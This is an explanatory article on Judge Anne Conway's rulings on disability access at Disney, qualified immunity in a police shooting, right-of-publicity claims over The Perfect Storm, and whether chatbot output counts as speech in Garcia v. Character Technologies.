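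Until October 2013, Disney gave disabled visitors a Guest Assistance Card that could shorten or remove their wait for a ride. People counterfeited the cards, sold unexpired ones online and advertised unauthorized tours led by cardholders, according to the district court's order in *A.L. v. Walt Disney*. Disney replaced the card with the Disability Access Service. A visitor using it goes to a ride, gets a return time and waits outside the line.

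Plaintiffs with severe autism argued that they needed nearly immediate access to every ride, in an order each had fixed in advance. Conway granted Disney summary judgment in 2016. She concluded that its new program already accommodated the plaintiffs, so no further change was necessary.

Thirty of these cases reached the Eleventh Circuit together, according to Justia's *A.L. v. Walt Disney Parks and Resorts US, Inc* (2018). In August 2018 the court upheld part of Conway's ruling but revived the claims about necessary modifications. AP's *Autistic visitors can proceed with lawsuits against Disney* reported that all thirty lawsuits could go on. Summary judgment was not possible because the two sides had conflicting evidence about whether the plaintiffs could cope with waiting or with a change in their routine.

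Conway then held a trial without a jury in the case of A.L., a man in his twenties whose developmental age was between five and seven. In *A. L. et al v. Walt Disney Parks and Resorts US, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2020), she wrote that he could read the numbers on a clock but could not tell time, though he understood that "tomorrow" meant a different time in the future. According to Justia's *A. L. v. Walt Disney Parks and Resorts US, Inc* (2022), he wanted either ten passes for each person in his party, which would let them onto rides without a return time, or unlimited use of FastPass, Disney's faster line.

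Conway again ruled for Disney, this time on facts she found after hearing the evidence, and appeals courts defer to such findings. The Eleventh Circuit affirmed on October 4, 2022. Judge Barbara Lagoa wrote that A.L. had not shown the changes were necessary, and the court also upheld Conway's finding that they would alter Disney's business model, according to Bloomberg Law's *Disney's Program for Autistic Guests Valid Under Disability Law* (2022). Either ground would have been enough. Unlimited access could alter the business model because a fast line slows down if enough people use it, and Disney had already seen people abuse the old card.

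The judgment settled only A.L.'s claim. The Eleventh Circuit noted in its 2022 opinion that his was one of more than forty such lawsuits in Florida and California. Another visitor with different needs could in principle still show that a change was necessary.

### The shooting of Andrew Scott

At about 1:30 a.m. on July 15, 2012, sheriff's deputies in Lake County, Florida, were looking for a speeding motorcyclist. They knocked loudly on the door of Andrew Scott's apartment without saying who they were. Scott had nothing to do with the chase. When he opened the door holding a handgun, Deputy Richard Sylvester shot and killed him. Miranda Mauck, who was in the apartment with Scott, and the representatives of his estate sued Sylvester and the sheriff, Gary Borders.

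The claims against Sylvester depended on qualified immunity, which protects government officials from having to pay damages personally. To overcome it, a plaintiff must show that the official violated a constitutional right that was "clearly established" at the time. This usually means that earlier court decisions had given fair warning that such conduct was illegal in similar circumstances. A plaintiff can therefore lose even if the official violated the Constitution. In a shooting case, the court judges the officer's use of force by what a reasonable officer could have perceived at that moment, not by what people learned later.

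Conway granted summary judgment to the defendants in September 2014. She thought a reasonable officer could have seen an immediate threat when Scott opened the door holding a gun. Scott, she wrote, had made a "fateful decision" to answer the door armed. That phrase places much of the responsibility on a man who did not know that the people outside were deputies and who had a right to keep a gun at home. But the legal test does not depend on whether the person who died did anything wrong. A three-judge panel affirmed her ruling in 2015.

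The plaintiffs then asked all the Eleventh Circuit's active judges to rehear the case, but a majority voted against it on March 16, 2017 (*Amy Young v. Gary S. Borders*). Judge Frank Hull agreed with the refusal, arguing that no earlier decision had clearly established that Sylvester was breaking the law.

Judge Beverly Martin dissented. On the plaintiffs' version of the evidence, which governs at summary judgment, Scott had kept the gun pointed at the ground and was backing away when Sylvester fired. Martin also thought the deputies had broken the law before the door opened, because police may walk up to a home and knock as any visitor might, but visitors do not normally arrive in the middle of the night with guns drawn. She argued that the Second Amendment right to keep a gun at home for self-defense means little if the police can shoot someone for holding one at the front door.

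Martin's account of the facts makes the shooting look much less reasonable than Conway's ruling does. But the plaintiffs also had to show that the shooting violated clearly established law, which is often the harder part of a qualified immunity case. The vote left Conway's ruling in place, and no jury heard the claims.

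## How has she ruled on free speech in films, videos and chatbot output?

In 2002, Conway twice rejected claims by people who objected to how commercial entertainment had used them or their relatives. In 2025, a chatbot company asked her to end a lawsuit on free speech grounds, and she refused at that stage.

### *The Perfect Storm*

In October 1991, the swordfishing boat *Andrea Gail* sank in a huge storm off New England, killing its captain, Billy Tyne, and five crew members. Sebastian Junger told the story in his 1997 book *The Perfect Storm*, and Warner Bros. bought the film rights the same year. The film came out in June 2000, with George Clooney as Tyne, and made more than $150 million at the box office.

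Warner did not ask the families' permission or pay them, according to *Missing the Right of Publicity Boat*, a law review article about the lawsuit that followed (Tabach-Bank, 2004). Nobody knows what happened on the boat after it left port, so the filmmakers had to invent much of the story. They portrayed Tyne as a down-and-out captain obsessed with the next big catch, and made up a scene in which he berates his crew for wanting to go home. They told viewers that the film was based on a true story, and added in the closing credits that they had created dialogue and some of the events and characters.

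In August 2000, six people sued Warner and two production companies for $10.35 million in compensation, plus punitive damages. They were Tyne's two daughters and former wife, the son and former wife of crew member Dale Murphy, and Douglas Kosco, who had left the crew just before the last voyage.

#### Florida's section 540.08

Their main claim relied on section 540.08 of the Florida Statutes, a 1967 law that bars anyone from publicly using a person's name, photograph or other likeness "for purposes of trade or for any commercial or advertising purpose" without consent. This protection, known as a right of publicity, lasts for forty years after death in Florida. A surviving spouse or child can sue if the dead person did not authorize anyone else to license the name. A successful plaintiff can recover a reasonable royalty and sometimes punitive damages. The statute exempts news reports and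 similar presentations of "current and legitimate public interest", as long as they do not use the name for advertising.

The studio made *The Perfect Storm* to earn money, but a Florida appeals court had already read "commercial purpose" narrowly in *Loft v. Fuller* (1981). Robert Loft was a pilot on an airliner that crashed in the Everglades in 1972. His family sued after a book and then a film retold reports that his ghost had appeared after the crash. The court held that the statute covers only the use of a name to directly promote a product or service. Making money from a book or film was not enough, because nearly all books, magazines and newspapers are sold to make money.

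In 1984, however, a Florida appeals court let a condominium doorman sue under the statute because postcards and posters advertising the building used his photograph without his consent.

#### Conway's ruling

In January 2002, after both sides had gathered evidence, Warner asked for summary judgment in *Tyne v. Time Warner* (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2002). Conway granted it on every count on May 9, a month before the trial was due to start.

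The plaintiffs argued that marketing and distributing the film was itself a commercial purpose. Conway thought *Loft* had settled that question. She found no evidence that Warner had used the plaintiffs' or the dead men's names and likenesses "to directly promote" the film. Warner also sold T-shirts and posters, but none showed Tyne, Murphy or the plaintiffs.

Gregg Thomas, one of Warner's lawyers, described this ruling more broadly in *MediaLawLetter* (2002), MLRC's newsletter for media lawyers. He wrote that Conway had held that neither a film nor "any advertising or promotion" of it counts as a commercial purpose. The passage Tabach-Bank quotes from her order is narrower because it rests on the lack of evidence. According to the film industry's brief on appeal, the record did not show Warner using the plaintiffs' names to advertise the film, so Conway hardly needed to decide whether such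 advertising counts as a commercial purpose.

Thomas also listed the public-interest exemption among Conway's holdings, but Conway wrote that she "need not extensively address" it because she had already found no commercial purpose. The exemption was at most a secondary reason for her decision.

Conway also held that the First Amendment protected the film, even though Warner had made it for profit and advertised it heavily. She quoted *Joseph Burstyn v. Wilson*, a 1952 decision in which the Supreme Court reasoned that books and newspapers keep their constitutional protection when publishers sell them for profit, and saw no reason to treat films differently.

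The plaintiffs' most original argument was that the First Amendment protects fiction, but not when a studio passes it off as fact. Both sides agreed that Junger's book contained no important falsehoods, so the plaintiffs pointed to the changes Warner had made for the film. Conway rejected this argument, writing that the truth of the events was "of no import" to whether Warner had published anyone's likeness without authorization. The wording of section 540.08 supports her, since it covers the purpose of the use and consent but does not mention accuracy.

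Accuracy did matter to the privacy claims, but they failed too. Tyne's daughters sued for false light, a claim against someone who knowingly or recklessly publicizes a false and highly offensive picture of a person. But they objected to how their father was portrayed, and in Florida the right of privacy belongs to the person portrayed. Relatives can sue only if the publication also violated their own privacy, and Conway found that the daughters could not show this.

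Murphy's son and former wife sued for public disclosure of private facts. Conway ruled against them because the disclosed facts must be true, and they had argued that the film's whole portrayal of them was fictional. A false light claim would have fit that complaint much better, but they had not brought one. Tyne's former wife originally brought a false light claim but withdrew it.

#### The appeal

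The plaintiffs appealed. Section 540.08 is a state law, so on July 9, 2003, in *Tyne v. Time Warner Entertainment Company, L.P* (US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, 2003), a three-judge panel asked Florida's Supreme Court how far the law applied to the facts of the case.

There was a reasonable argument against Conway's reading. The exemption for news covers only uses that are not advertising, and it is hard to see why anyone would need it if the statute bans only direct promotion. The Florida Bar's entertainment law section told the Eleventh Circuit that *Loft* was wrong. Tabach-Bank, writing before Florida's Supreme Court answered, thought Conway was right and warned that a broader reading would threaten many kinds of creative work. The concern is serious because a ban on every profitable use of a real name would reach most biographies.

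The justices heard the case on February 4, 2004, according to public broadcaster WFSU's record of the argument, *Erica Tyne v. Time Warner Entertainment Co., L.P* (2004). Groups representing film studios, publishers, booksellers and newspapers filed briefs. The court issued its opinion, *Tyne v. Time Warner Entertainment Company, L.P* (Supreme Court of Florida, 2005), on April 21, 2005. Justice Charles Wells, a founder of the firm where Conway had become a partner in 1981, wrote it.

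The court narrowed the question to whether the statute's wording covers publications that do not directly promote a product or service, and answered that it does not. It approved *Loft* and said that the same rule applies to films. It added that its answer did not rule out claims under other statutes or the common law (law developed through judges' decisions).

The Eleventh Circuit affirmed Conway's summary judgment on September 26, 2005, in *Tyne v. Time Warner Entertainment Company, L.P* (US Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, 2005). It relied on the answer from the Florida Supreme Court, which had agreed with Conway's reading of section 540.08. The three-page opinion does not discuss the First Amendment, so the affirmance did not depend on her constitutional ruling.

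### A commercial video

Conway also applied the same statute in *Lane v. MRA Holdings, LLC* (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2002). The plaintiff sued five companies involved in making, selling or advertising a commercial video that included her image. On November 26, 2002, Conway granted summary judgment against the plaintiff on seven of her eight counts, including all five under section 540.08. As in *Tyne*, she reasoned that the plaintiff appeared as a participant in an expressive work and was not shown endorsing a product. The surviving count, which was not part of the motions before Conway, alleged fraud by the company that had filmed or acquired the footage, based on what the cameraman allegedly said about how it would be used.

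### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of using Character.AI, an app that lets people talk to chatbots playing characters. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. She also sued Google, which had rehired the founders that summer as part of a $2.7 billion deal.

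Garcia's claims included product liability, negligence, wrongful death, deceptive trade practices and unjust enrichment. The defendants moved to dismiss, so Conway had to assume the alleged facts were true. Her order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (No. 6:24-cv-1903, US District Court for the Middle District of Florida), filed on May 21, 2025, let nearly all the claims proceed.

She dismissed one claim, intentional infliction of emotional distress, because Florida law typically requires offensive physical contact for such a claim and the alleged conduct was directed at Setzer, not his mother. The founders also argued that a Florida court had no jurisdiction over them. Conway denied their motions but let them renew them after 90 days, so that Garcia could first gather evidence on jurisdiction.

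Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app. But Garcia alleged that Google had originally built the underlying model, supplied computing power the app needed to run, and known about the dangers through its own research. Conway held that these allegations were enough to support claims that Google had supplied a defective component and had aided Character Technologies' wrongdoing.

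She also had to decide whether the app was a product, because courts generally do not apply product liability to words and ideas. She held that it was a product for Garcia's claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks and the chatbots' human mannerisms, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions within the app.

#### Is chatbot output speech?

The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment barred the whole lawsuit because users have a right to receive the chatbots' speech. Conway agreed that Character Technologies could assert its users' rights, comparing the company to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a law on behalf of young men barred from buying beer. But the company still had to show that the chatbots' output was speech, and at this stage she was "not prepared to hold" that it was.

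The defendants had compared chatbots to video games and social media, which have First Amendment protection. Conway said the question was *how* they were similar. Video games are protected because they communicate ideas through features such as characters, dialogue and plot. The defendants had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech" (an LLM, or large language model, is the kind of AI that writes a chatbot's replies). She also drew on a 2024 opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves content decisions to an AI.

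The main argument for the ruling is that speech requires a speaker. Garcia argued that output is speech only if it reflects a human's intent to communicate a message, according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*. Conway did not adopt that test, but the question she took from Barrett suggests a similar requirement.

EFF, a digital rights group, replied that chatbot output can reflect the choices of developers and users, and that users have a right to receive information. It warned that without protection for this output, the government could ban chatbots that criticize it. The free speech group FIRE urged an early appeal in its *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), calling Conway's analysis "cursory."

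The critics are right that Conway said little about users after agreeing that the company could assert their rights. But she left open whether the chatbots' output was speech, and a ruling that it was might not have ended the case. Garcia's complaint about age checks, for example, did not depend entirely on what the chatbots said.

The parties settled, so Conway never gave a final answer. Character.AI has since entered Chapter 11 bankruptcy and is looking for a buyer (Dupré, 2026, *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*).

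### Comparing the rulings

Conway ruled for Warner in *Tyne* on evidence, and the important facts were not in dispute. The film's director had testified about what he had invented, and she could check whether Warner had used anyone's likeness on its merchandise. She decided *Garcia* on the pleadings, the written claims that open a case, so she had only the complaint and the lawyers' arguments. She had no evidence about how the model produced its replies or how much its developers had shaped them, which could matter a great deal to whether the output was expressive.

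The stage of the case explains only part of the difference. A judge can dismiss a case on First Amendment grounds if the law is clear enough, and the Supreme Court had held fifty years before *Tyne* that the First Amendment protects films. In *Garcia*, Conway had no binding decision about chatbots to follow. The claims also differed, because the *Tyne* plaintiffs objected to a portrayal, while Garcia alleged that a defective product had contributed to her son's death.

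The *Garcia* order cites two of Conway's earlier rulings, one from 2012 on how to plead fraud and one from 2014 on outrageous conduct, but not *Tyne* or *Lane*. *Tyne* would have given Character Technologies limited help because it concerned whether a film made for profit keeps its protection, and nobody doubted that the film was speech.
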